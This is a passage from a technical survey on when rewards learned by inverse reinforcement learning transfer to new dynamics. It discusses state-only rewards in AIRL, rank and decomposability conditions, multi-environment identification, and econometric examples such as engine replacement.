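| Change in best value | +2/9 | −1/9 |
| Regret of always choosing "stay" | 5/9 | 5/9 |

An engineer can therefore calculate exactly what a poor policy would cost without knowing whether the robot was better off before the change.

### Does anyone need transfer to every law?

The theorem may seem to require more than any user needs, since no robot has to work under every transition law in a neighbourhood. A traffic planner, for example, knows which street will close. Many published economic predictions also concern a particular change in market conditions that the agent doesn't control, and the usual assumptions about the reward are enough for those predictions.

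This objection is right about the planner's list of targets, but a shorter list may not make the task easier, because even a single unrelated target requires knowing the reward up to a constant. The requirement weakens only if the user can say which transitions will stay the same. A single local change, such as the bridge diversion, requires comparing V only once, at the old and new destinations, but S − 1 independent comparisons determine V up to a constant.

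The car maker can't draw up such a list, because it learns the reward before it knows the target. Even a user with one target in mind usually has to estimate its transition probabilities. If the user knows nothing else about them, the laws that fit a finite sample form a full-dimensional set. The exceptional laws that leave behaviour unchanged form too thin a set for any finite sample to confirm that the target is one of them.

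A better reason to doubt that users need so much is that the theorem counts any change in a softmax agent's probabilities as a failure, while an engineer who wants only the best command in each room can tolerate some ambiguity in the reward. Suppose again that the dynamics change so that "switch" works 60 per cent of the time, and that the true reward is the sunlight reward plus k times the shaping term that turns it into the switching reward. The best commands are then the same for every k below 6, or for every k below 51 if "switch" works only 51 per cent of the time. The engineer therefore needs some reason to believe that k is below the relevant limit, but doesn't need its exact value.

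## Which assumptions about the reward make it transfer?

Choices in a single environment leave S − 1 numbers about the reward undetermined, not counting its overall level. An engineer who can observe the agent in only one environment has to rely on assumptions to determine them. The best-known assumption in machine learning is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action, so r(s,a) becomes r(s). Economists more often make an assumption about the reward for a particular action.

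### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the state-only assumption into a method called AIRL. They call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of transition laws, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every law in the set. A disentangled reward therefore transfers exactly to the whole set.

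AIRL trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The policy acts in the training environment, and the classifier estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy. The estimate has the form

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / [ exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s) ],

where π is the current policy and f is the function that the classifier learns. The policy receives log D − log(1 − D) for each step, which works out as f − log π(a|s), so it maximises f plus the usual entropy bonus. If training succeeds, the policy ends up matching the expert and the classifier can only guess, so D is 1/2 everywhere. This makes f equal to log π(a|s), with the expert's choice probabilities as π.

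If f can be any function of the state and action, AIRL therefore learns the log of the choice probabilities. This is the reward with V = 0, which is no better than a copied policy. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The engineer will reuse the reward g, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state and each action leads to one next state s' with certainty. Then log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so g = r and h = V is a solution. The reward transfers if every other solution has the same g up to a constant.

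### What the theorems assume

The main theorem in Fu and colleagues assumes that the training dynamics are decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, and the dynamics are decomposable if chains of these links connect every pair of states. The theorem also assumes that the true and learned rewards depend only on the state and that the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy. Under these assumptions, the two rewards differ by a constant, so the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics.

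Suppose an agent goes from a state S to either A or B and then always returns to S. We can infer from its choices how much it prefers A to B. But no state leads to both S and either A or B, so S isn't linked to them. We can therefore raise the reward of S by 1 and lower those of A and B by γ without changing any choice under these dynamics. If new dynamics let the agent wait in S, the same change could affect what it chooses. Fu and colleagues note that adding an action in every state that lets the agent stay there can make the dynamics decomposable.

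Fu and colleagues use the same three states to argue the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. Suppose the actual reward is 1 in A and −1 in B, but the learned reward gives +1 for the action "go to A" and −1 for "go to B". If the two actions then swap effects, the agent keeps choosing "go to A", which now leads to B. This argument works for rewards of the form r(s,a), but their converse also covers r(s,a,s'). There it is too strong, because the 1999 theorem on shaping shows that adding W(s) − γW(s'), which depends on s', never changes the optimal policy, whatever the dynamics. An engineer could therefore keep all of f instead of g alone, provided the program evaluates h at the state the agent actually reaches.

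The main theorem also needs an assumption that its statement leaves out, such as deterministic transitions. Two state-only rewards that fit the same choices differ by V(s) minus γ times the expected V at the next state. Since this difference can't depend on the action, every action from s must lead to the same expected V. The proof infers that all states reachable from s have the same V, which follows if transitions are deterministic but not in general if they are random.

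Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with an example in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, so all states are linked. One reward is the same everywhere, and another is 10 higher in one state. Under both, the agent chooses at random because its actions make no difference. If the dynamics change so that the agent can steer, it heads for the higher-reward state under the second reward but not under the first.

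Fu and colleagues do assume deterministic dynamics in a separate theorem, which shows that AIRL's g recovers the true reward. They need this assumption because log π(a|s) doesn't depend on which state follows. If an action can lead to several next states with different values of h, f can't equal log π(a|s) for all of them.

### The exact condition

We can replace decomposability with a condition that also works for random outcomes. The difference between two state-only rewards that fit the choices is (I − γP_a)V, and it must be the same for every action a. Subtracting the expression for a reference action J leaves (P_a − P_J)V = 0. Conversely, any V that satisfies this equation for all actions gives a shaping term that depends only on the state. Therefore:

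*Choices identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if V is constant whenever (P_a − P_J)V = 0 for all actions a.*

For every nonconstant function of the state, there must be some state where the agent's choice of action changes the function's expected value at the next step. This requires the vertically stacked matrices P_a − P_J to have rank S − 1. Two actions with randomly drawn transition probabilities are enough, with probability one.

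Decomposability is always necessary for this condition. If the links leave a group of states unconnected to the rest, let V be 1 in the group and 0 elsewhere. From each state, either all actions lead into the group or none do, so they have the same expected V. When each action has one outcome, decomposability is also sufficient, because (P_a − P_J)V = 0 then means that V is the same at all the successors of a state.

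In the two-room robot example, P_switch − P_stay has the rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying it by V gives zero only if V is the same in both rooms, so the condition holds. We can now recover the reward from the choices. Because the reward doesn't depend on the command, the log-odds of "switch" against "stay" are

log π(switch|s) − log π(stay|s) = γ[(P_switch − P_stay)V](s).

The robot chooses "switch" in room 1 58 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1/3, so V is 4/3 higher in room 2. The equation for "stay" then gives a reward difference between the rooms of 1/3 + (1 − γ) × 4/3 = 1, which is the sunlight reward. The switching reward explains the same choices but depends on the command, so the state-only assumption rules it out.

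### An exclusion restriction, and what counts as a state

Economists would call the state-only assumption an exclusion restriction, because it excludes the action from the reward. Under this assumption, the agent can prefer one action to another only because of the states they lead to.

If the reward depends only on the state, any reluctance the driver has to take the bridge must come from the riverside street beyond it. An engineer who assumes this will predict that the driver crosses on half of all mornings once the bridge leads to the hillside street. If the driver dislikes the bridge itself, the true figure remains 29 per cent.

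The engineer could allow for this by making "on the bridge" a separate state, followed by the riverside street. A state-only reward can then represent a dislike of the bridge. But the driver has no choices on the bridge or the valley road, so the two streets beyond them are no longer linked. The choices at the junction again reveal only a sum of the rewards for the bridge and the street. Whether a reward is state-only depends on how the engineer describes the environment, and a description detailed enough to make the assumption true may not satisfy the exact condition.

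### Mazes and ants

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered this reward. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, AIRL learned a shaped version, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics did little better than random choice.

They then tried two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go around the left side during training and the right side in the test. Only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The policies trained on rewards that could depend on actions headed for the old path, which was now blocked.

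The second task involved a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then tested transfer by shrinking and disabling two of its front legs. Arnob (2020) explains in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the disabled joints were about 150 times harder to move. Under a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The reward therefore carried over the direction of travel, but the policy averaged only 130 over five runs, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied with GAIL, an imitation method, scored −59, and an earlier adversarial method scored about −44 whether or not its reward was state-only.

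The state-only assumption also lowered AIRL's scores in the original environments. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not, compared with 1,811 for the expert. The true reward in that task may depend on actions, or the restricted version may be harder to train. Arnob observes that the settings that make AIRL good at transfer differ from those that make it good at imitation.

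After several groups had reported poor transfer with AIRL, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tasks and added more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice the normal length. Transfer depended heavily on the algorithm that trained the policy. When they learned the reward with PPO, which uses only fresh data from the current policy, and then retrained with SAC, which reuses old data, performance came close to that of training on the true reward in all five transfers. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. All of these variants assumed a state-only reward, so a failed transfer in such an experiment isn't by itself evidence against that assumption.

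In more recent experiments, Villin and colleagues test transfer on random mazes and on stochastic dynamics that the learner has not seen. They study which training environments to choose, not whether a state-only reward from one environment carries over.

### Other conditions on the dynamics

Several other papers give conditions for identifying a restricted reward. They differ in their assumptions about the dynamics and about what the reward can depend on.

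| Work | Reward | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | state only | decomposable, one outcome per action |
| *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) | state only | several suitably chosen environments |
| Kim and colleagues | state and action, but not time | deterministic, with a deadline and no common rhythm |
| Cao and colleagues | state only, or state and action but not time | random outcomes allowed, subject to rank conditions |
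| Zhang and colleagues | state only | P − I has rank S − 1, where P averages over the expert's actions |

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh) doesn't assume that the agent has an entropy bonus. A perfectly optimal agent's choices don't reveal the scale of its reward, so, as Cao and colleagues point out, its state-only reward can be identified only up to a scale and a constant, even with several environments.

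Kim and colleagues let the reward depend on actions but assume that the agent faces a known deadline. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the log-odds of action a against J are simply r(s,a) − r(s,J). One step earlier, they also include γ[(P_a − P_J)v](s), where v is the value of having one step left. Subtracting one set of log-odds from the other isolates γ(P_a − P_J)v. If our exact condition holds, this determines v up to a constant, and the reward follows from

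r(s,a) = log π_last(a|s) + v(s).

A deadline therefore makes the robot's two rewards easy to tell apart. At the last step, a robot with the sunlight reward has no reason to prefer either command, while one with the switching reward still chooses "switch" in room 1 62 per cent of the time.

A longer horizon provides more equations and allows a weaker condition. Kim and colleagues consider deterministic dynamics in which every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other. They prove that a long enough horizon identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if no number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. The agent that alternates between S and the other two states does not meet this condition because all its cycles have even length. One action that leaves the state unchanged is enough to meet it, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist studying the preferences of mice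 to build a maze in which the mouse can stay still. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random outcomes and to a known reward at the deadline. Both results require the observer to see how choices change as the deadline approaches, which takes many episodes.

Zhang and colleagues describe their rank condition, that P − I has rank S − 1, as necessary and sufficient for identifying a state-only reward, but it is neither. It is not sufficient because it holds in the example where every action leads to every state with equal probability, and there the choices give no information about the reward. To see that it is not necessary, suppose the agent can wait at a fork or enter one of two rooms that it can never leave. The fork links all three states, so choices identify the reward, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. The proof shows that the potential V is unique up to a constant once we know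 the difference between the two rewards, but it doesn't show that this difference is a constant, as identification requires.

The paper uses random matrix theory to argue that the rank condition is almost sure to hold in large environments. It assumes that each row of P is equally likely to be any list of probabilities. As the number of states S grows, all but one of the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different functions, approach 1. But identification depends on P_a − P_J. If we draw a matrix this way for each action, P_a and P_J both approach the uniform matrix, and their difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√S. With 2,500 states, the largest singular value of the difference is only about 0.06. The exact condition still holds with probability one, but the choices carry less information about V as S grows.

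Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of what can go wrong when actions have very little influence. An agent moves between two states and gains 1 for each step in state 1. In one training environment its actions do nothing. In the other, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by a small amount β. Infinite data from both environments would identify the reward. But if β is 0.01, the agent chooses this action 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent if it lost 1 per step in state 1 instead. An observer needs about 50,000 visits to state 0 to separate these figures by even two standard errors. Mistaking the reward for its opposite matters if the agent moves to an environment where it can decide whether to stay in state 1. It should then stay 66 per cent of the time, but an agent trained on the opposite reward stays only 36 per cent.

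### Rust's engines and rewards built from known features

The state-only assumption makes little sense for the bus depot, because replacing an engine costs money. Rust's assumption that a replacement costs the same amount R at every mileage is also an exclusion restriction. It means that the reward for one action, replacement, doesn't depend on the state, whereas AIRL assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the action.

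If we take replacement as the reference action, its reward r_J is −R in every state. We then know the reference reward up to a constant, so the choices identify the whole reward up to a constant, whatever the dynamics. If we also fix the running cost of a new engine at zero, the choices determine R.

Rust also described running costs by a simple function of mileage, such as a straight line. The reward is then a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = Σ_k θ_k φ_k(s,a), with unknown weights θ_k. In the depot, one feature is the mileage if the manager keeps the engine, and another is 1 if the manager replaces it. Write φ_k,a for the column that holds feature k under action a in every state. Since the choices identify r_a − A_a r_J, the weights must satisfy

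Σ_k θ_k (φ_k,a − A_a φ_k,J) = log p_a − A_a log p_J

for every action a. Everything except the weights is known, so these are ordinary linear equations. They have at most one solution if no weighted sum of the features is a shaping term of the training dynamics, apart from the sum with all weights zero. A feature that is the same everywhere has to be left out, because the choices can't reveal its weight.

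Features may depend on actions, so this approach can include penalties for actions that a state-only reward leaves out. A state-only reward is a special case with one feature per state. Fu and colleagues made g a linear function in their maze and ant experiments, so those experiments relied on the reward being linear as well as state-only.

### When choices can contradict an assumption

An assumption is testable if some choice probabilities would be incompatible with it. The observed choices supply S(A − 1) independent numbers. Suppose the assumed form of the reward has K free parameters, including its overall level, and the choices identify the reward up to a constant. Then estimating the parameters uses K − 1 of the numbers, and the remaining S(A − 1) − (K − 1) can be used to test the assumption.

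| Assumption | Free parameters | Testable restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | S | S(A − 2) + 1 |
| Constant replacement cost, two actions | S + 1 | 0 |
| The same, with running costs linear in mileage | 3 | S − 2 |

Rust's assumption that the replacement cost is constant can't be tested on its own, because a model with only that assumption can fit any choice probabilities that are all positive. Adding the assumption that running costs are linear makes the model testable, with 88 restrictions when there are 90 mileage brackets.

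A state-only reward places one testable restriction on the robot's choices. "Switch" has opposite effects in the two rooms, so its log-odds in one room must be the negative of its log-odds in the other, as they are when the robot chooses it 58 per cent of the time in one room and 42 per cent in the other. Suppose the robot is rewarded for sunlight but loses 0.5 in reward for the effort of each "switch". It then chooses "switch" 47 per cent of the time in room 1 and 30 per cent in room 2, and no state-only reward can fit both frequencies. If the engineer adds effort as a feature, the model fits and correctly recovers both the sunlight reward and the effort penalty. But it then has as many parameters as it can estimate, which leaves no restriction to test.

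Cao and colleagues give general conditions for an action-independent reward to be identifiable. A policy may not be compatible with any such reward, just as a policy with a deadline may not be compatible with a reward that stays the same over time. If a policy fails a test of compatibility, the test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. It could be the assumption about the features, the discount factor or the distribution of the shocks.

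### How a false assumption can fit

A reward passes the test if it equals some reward of the assumed form plus a shaping term for the training dynamics. The test therefore can't detect an added shaping term, which is the kind of error that spoils transfer.

For instance, if the robot's true reward is the switching reward, the state-only model passes its test perfectly, because the sunlight reward implies the same choices. But after the wiring fault in the earlier example, the model predicts a 42 per cent chance of "switch" in room 1, while the true chance is 66 per cent.

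If the errors in an assumption were random, enough data would almost always expose them. Errors in economic models are often less random, because an asset's resale value enters the reward in much the same way as a shaping term. Suppose a used engine sells for δ less with every thousand miles on it. Replacing an engine with x thousand miles then really costs R + δx. Let the running cost be cx per month, and let a bus cover m thousand miles a month on average, whatever its mileage. Adding the shaping term with V(x) = δx, and then the constant γδm, turns the true reward into

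keep: −[c − (1 − γ)δ] x

replace: −(R − γδm).

This reward has a constant replacement cost and linear running costs, so Rust's assumptions fit the manager's choices exactly, except in the highest mileage bracket, where mileage can't rise further. The estimated running cost is too low by (1 − γ)δ per thousand miles. The estimated replacement cost contains m, the monthly distance on the old routes, but the analyst can't tell this from the choices. If the buses move to shorter routes, the estimate is out of date.

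The simpler depot with only new and old engines shows roughly how large the error is. Suppose the depot gets 1 more for a used engine in new condition than for an old one. The manager's choices then imply that an old engine costs 3.20 a month to run, but an analyst who assumes a constant replacement cost will still estimate 2.20. For the gentler routes, this analyst will predict the replacement rates we found earlier, 7 per cent for new engines and 64 per cent for old ones. The manager will actually replace 5 per cent of new engines and 71 per cent of old ones.

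## When does behaviour observed in several environments suffice?

A false assumption about the reward can go unnoticed in one environment because the error it causes is a shaping term there. In a second environment the same error is usually not a shaping term, so it affects what the agent does. An observer who sees the same agent in both environments, or two agents with the same reward, therefore often doesn't need the assumption.

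Suppose the observer knows the choice probabilities under two transition laws, P¹ and P². The choices under each law determine the reward up to that law's shaping space, so any two rewards that fit the choices under both laws differ by a function in the intersection of the two spaces. More environments can shrink this intersection further, but it always contains the constants.

The robot in two rooms shows how this works. For each command, let the gap be its reward in room 2 minus its reward in room 1. Under the sunlight reward both gaps are 1. Under the switching reward the gap is 0 for "stay" and −1 for "switch". The robot's log-odds, averaged over the rooms, reveal how the commands compare on average, so only the gaps are in doubt. If L is the log-odds of "switch" in room 1, the choices imply

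gap of "switch" = ratio × gap of "stay" − (1 + ratio) × L,

where the ratio is (1 + 2x_switch)/(1 + 2x_stay), as before. In training the ratio is 2 and L is 1/3, so the gap of "switch" is twice the gap of "stay", minus 1. Both rewards satisfy this equation.

With the slipping wheels and the stronger motor, the ratio is still 2 and the robot behaves as before, so the observer gets the same equation and learns nothing new. After the wiring fault, the ratio is 0.5, and a robot that likes sunlight has L = −1/3. The gap of "switch" must also equal half the gap of "stay", plus 0.5. Only gaps of 1 and 1 satisfy both equations, so the observer now knows that the robot likes sunlight.

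### The rank condition

In general, the observer can check whether two environments are enough by placing their shaping matrices side by side:

[ E − γP¹, E − γP² ].

This matrix has S·A rows and 2S columns. Each half has rank S, so the full matrix has rank 2S minus the dimension of the intersection of the halves' column spaces. The choices therefore identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2S − 1.

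Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments suffice if they are "value-distinguishing", meaning that a function can be a shaping term in both only if its potential in one of them is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping the reward, so that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into the rank condition, which is easier to check, and proved that it is necessary as well as sufficient. They drew 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35.

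Two environments can also provide evidence against the model. They supply 2S(A − 1) independent choice probabilities, while a reward known up to a constant has S·A − 1 free parameters. If the rank condition holds, this leaves S(A − 2) + 1 testable restrictions. For the robot, the only restriction is that the log-odds averaged over the rooms must be the same in both environments. If these averages differ, the robot's reward may have changed between the two environments, or another assumption may be wrong.

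The transition law can even stay the same if the observer sees two agents with the same reward and different, known discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show that the behaviour of such a pair identifies the reward up to a constant, under the same condition on the dynamics that makes a state-only reward identifiable from one agent. In the robot's training environment the ratio is 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 10 for γ = 0.9. It is difficult to find two agents who are known to have the same reward and whose discount factors are known to differ by a given amount.

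### Transfer when the reward is still unknown

An engineer with a particular target may need less than the rank condition requires. Exact transfer requires only that every function in the intersection of the two shaping spaces is also a shaping term of the target law. Rolland and colleagues state this as a second rank condition. Adding the target as a third environment must raise the matrix's rank by exactly S. Observing the agent in the target would then reveal nothing more about its reward.

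This weaker condition matters because some rewards remain unidentified however many environments the observer sees. Suppose the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather in the bicycle courier's city. A reward that depends only on the weather is a shaping term, whatever the weather pattern, because the courier receives the same total from it under every policy. We therefore can't learn from the courier's choices how much they enjoy sunshine for its own sake, but we don't need to know this to predict their choices unless they gain some influence over the weather.

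Rolland and colleagues tested transfer in a windy grid of 100 cells. At each step the wind blows in one of four directions and pushes the agent one cell further. The direction is part of the state, and the environments differ in how often each wind blows. Once the learner had seen experts in four environments, the learned reward produced the optimal policy under a new distribution of winds, although the reward was still wrong. A fifth expert did not improve the result. They conjectured that the number of experts needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

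Let V(x,w) be a potential that depends on the cell x and the wind w. The distribution of winds affects a shaping term only through the average of V over the next wind. Suppose a function is a shaping term under two distributions p and q, and the agent's moves link all the cells. Then Σ_w [p(w) − q(w)] V(x,w) must be the same in every cell. Four distributions normally give three independent conditions of this kind, and V must then be a function of the cell plus a function of the wind. A shaping term with such a potential remains one under any other distribution of winds, so four environments are enough.

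The result also applies to economic models in which a firm faces shocks it doesn't control. Rolland and colleagues studied a firm that chooses its investment while its productivity fluctuates, with 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity. Observing the firm at two levels of volatility gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The second rank condition still held for a target with volatility at least 15 times as high. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the two environments identified all three weights.

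### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition treats any difference between the shaping spaces as sufficient, which is right only if the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. Suppose the robot's second environment is like training except that "switch" works 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. The ratio is 2.02 and the rank condition holds. But the two equations for the gaps are now almost the same. If L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds in the two environments, solving the equations gives

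gap of "stay" = (3.02 L₂ − 3 L₁) / 0.02.

With about 41,000 observed choices in each environment, the standard error of each log-odds is 0.01. The estimated gap has a standard error of 2.1, more than twice the true gap of 1. If the wiring fault is the second environment instead, the solution for the gap is 2L₁ − L₂, and its standard error is 0.02.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of how much damage this can do. Their agent is rewarded in state 1 but has almost no influence over its state in training. The rank condition holds, yet the opposite reward explains both records of the agent's behaviour almost perfectly. They report that an agent trained on the opposite reward loses about 4.81 in a new environment.

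That figure fits a target in which the agent, in state 0, can either stay there or move permanently to state 1. (The printed definition puts the choice in state 1, which gives a loss of only about 1.1.) The agent should stay in state 0 on 21 per cent of steps, but after training on the opposite reward it stays on 96 per cent. An agent that chose at random would lose only 0.18.

Cao and colleagues had already warned that the equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't cause large errors in the solution. Rolland and colleagues give a test for estimated transition probabilities. If the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is large enough relative to the estimation error, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition too. This confirms that the shaping spaces differ, but it doesn't show how accurate the learned reward will be.

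Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between shaping spaces with principal angles. The first principal angle between two spaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Since all shaping spaces contain the constants, the first angle between any two is zero. The second angle is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. For the robot, the second angle is 37 degrees between the training environment and the one with the wiring fault, but only 0.23 degrees between the training environment and the one where "switch" works 51 per cent of the time.

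The angle between the two environments' shaping spaces determines how far a learned reward can be from the true one. If a learned reward makes the agent's observed behaviour nearly optimal in one environment, it lies close to the true reward plus some shaping term. These candidates form a narrow band along that environment's shaping space. A second environment gives another band, and the true reward lies where the two overlap. The overlap is small when the bands cross at a wide angle and long when they are nearly parallel.

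Let θ be the second principal angle, and suppose that under the learned reward the observed behaviour is within e of the optimum in each training environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the regret in any new environment is then at most

e / (κ sin²(θ/2)),

where κ depends on the environment and on the agent's entropy bonus. For the same e and κ, this bound is about 25,000 times larger for the 51 per cent environment than for the wiring fault.

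The bound is more useful for understanding the role of the angle than for predicting actual losses. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound on 1/κ includes the factor exp(2R/(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible reward in units of the shock scale. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, this factor alone is almost 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that their conditions cover the worst case and are not necessary. For more than two environments, they apply the bound to the pair with the widest angle, so it gives no guarantee when the reward can be identified from three environments together but not from any two of them.

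Their experiment is consistent with the theory. They used a grid of 36 cells in which a wind blew north for one expert and east for the other. A stronger wind widened the second principal angle. They drew ten random rewards, collected between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert, and tested the learned rewards with a wind blowing south and in a grid without wind where the four commands had changed places. Wider angles gave more accurate rewards and lower regret in both tests, especially in the second. But the learner needed many demonstrations even in this small grid. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, which a reward with fewer free parameters would reduce.

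### Choosing where to observe the agent

If demonstrations are hard to obtain and environments are easy to change, the learner should choose the environments carefully. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily alter an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select environments in which they expect the current reward estimate to perform worst. Villin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, report that this method produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments did, but that it lacks a theoretical guarantee.

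Villin and colleagues give a method, with a guarantee, for choosing the environments in which to observe an expert. They assume that the learner has a finite list of environments, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, and that the expert follows the policy that is optimal under an entropy bonus of known strength. The learner first takes the environments in turn until its estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice. It then always picks the environment that would provide the most information in the directions where the reward is still uncertain. It measures information by how strongly the optimal policy responds to a change in the reward.

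After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the regret in the worst environment on the list is at most proportional to 1/(nm), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the guaranteed regret therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, whereas it took four times as many in the earlier analysis by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the initial phase. If the learner instead keeps cycling through the environments, the guarantee gets worse as the list grows, because many demonstrations may be redundant.

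For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no environment on the list reveals. This term is finite only because Villin and colleagues limit the size of the weights. More demonstrations can't reduce it, so the learner needs a list that reveals more of those parts of the reward.

In one set of experiments, Villin and colleagues generated lists of ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They measured the worst regret over 1,000 environments that the learner had not seen. The table shows this regret, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations.

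| How the learner chose environments | All pairs about equally different | Some pairs similar, others very different |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative, no initial phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Most informative, after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment only, copied policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |

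Seeing several environments mattered most when they were all about equally different. Choosing carefully among them helped little in that case, but it did help when some were nearly redundant. The last two rows show that a reward learned in a single environment can transfer worse than a copied policy, because the best policy under a wrong reward can perform worse than the agent's old behaviour.

Villin and colleagues also tried 100 random mazes, where their method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Hence their claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. But that version skipped the initial phase, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The version with an initial phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Both versions often chose mazes that nobody could solve. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows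 that all the reachable cells are equally rewarding. All these experiments used simulated experts who fitted the model and small environments that the learner could solve exactly.

### When the observer can't choose

Economists can seldom assign people to environments, so they look for a variable that changes the transition probabilities but doesn't enter the reward. This is another exclusion restriction. If the agent expects the variable to keep its value, each value acts as a separate environment.

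Suppose the bus company has a second depot on the gentler routes described earlier. Let D be the reward for keeping an old engine minus the reward for keeping a new one. The first manager's choices imply that replacing an old engine is worth 1.9D + 0.53 more than keeping a new one. If the second manager replaces 7 per cent of new engines and 64 per cent of old ones, the same difference must also equal 2.64D + 2.15. These two expressions are equal when D is about −2.2, so an old engine costs about 2.2 a month more to run than a new one.

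If the second manager instead replaces 5 and 71 per cent, the result is 3.20. In that case, a used engine in new condition sells for more than an old one. An analyst with data from only the first depot could not have discovered this. The method fails if the rewards differ between the depots in ways that the one testable restriction doesn't detect. For example, gentler routes probably also save fuel, and may save more with old engines than with new ones.

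Variation over time is harder to use because today's choices also depend on what the agent expects after the record ends. Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) study this problem in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*. A short panel follows agents for fewer periods than they plan ahead, in an environment that may keep changing. If V_t is the value in period t, the rewards satisfy

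r_t,a = log p_t,a + V_t − γP_t,a V_(t+1).

In a stable environment, V_t and V_(t+1) are the same, so knowing the reward of one action is enough to find V. In a short panel, the values just after the last observed period remain unknown even when that reward is known.

Arcidiacono and Miller show that analysts can still predict the response to a temporary change in payoffs. Suppose a subsidy g_t(s,a) ends before the record does. Let Δ_t be the amount by which it raises the agent's value in period t. Then

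Δ_t(s) = log Σ_a p_t(a|s) exp( g_t(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P_t(s'|s,a) Δ_(t+1)(s') ).

Once the subsidy has ended, Δ is zero. The analyst can work backwards from there, using only the observed choice probabilities, to find how the subsidy would have changed each choice.

A change in the dynamics is different because it moves the agent between states whose values the analyst doesn't know. Arcidiacono and Miller find that the response is generally not identified, except when repeating a single action eventually erases the effect of earlier choices and the analyst knows the reward for that action. Replacing an engine erases earlier choices in this way, since the depot has a new engine the next month whatever the manager did before. Next month's replacement rates are 50 per cent for old engines and 10 per cent for new ones. If a replacement always costs the same, the value of having an old engine next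 month is therefore log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.6 lower than the value of having a new one. Two months of records are then enough to predict how the manager would have responded to one month on gentler routes.

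## What can be decided when the new behaviour is only bounded?

An analyst with records from only one environment may be unwilling to assume enough about the reward to identify it. Weaker assumptions, for example that a cost can't be negative, are easier to defend. They leave a range of possible rewards and therefore a range of predictions, which is sometimes narrow enough to act on.

Consider again the robot in two rooms after the wiring fault, when "stay" moves it to the other room half the time and "switch" never moves it. Apart from a constant, the robot's choices before the fault leave only one number about its reward undetermined. This is k, the multiple of the shaping term that we add to the sunlight reward:

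| Command | Reward in room 1 | Reward in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "stay" | 0 | 1 − k |
| "switch" | k/2 | 1 − 3k/2 |

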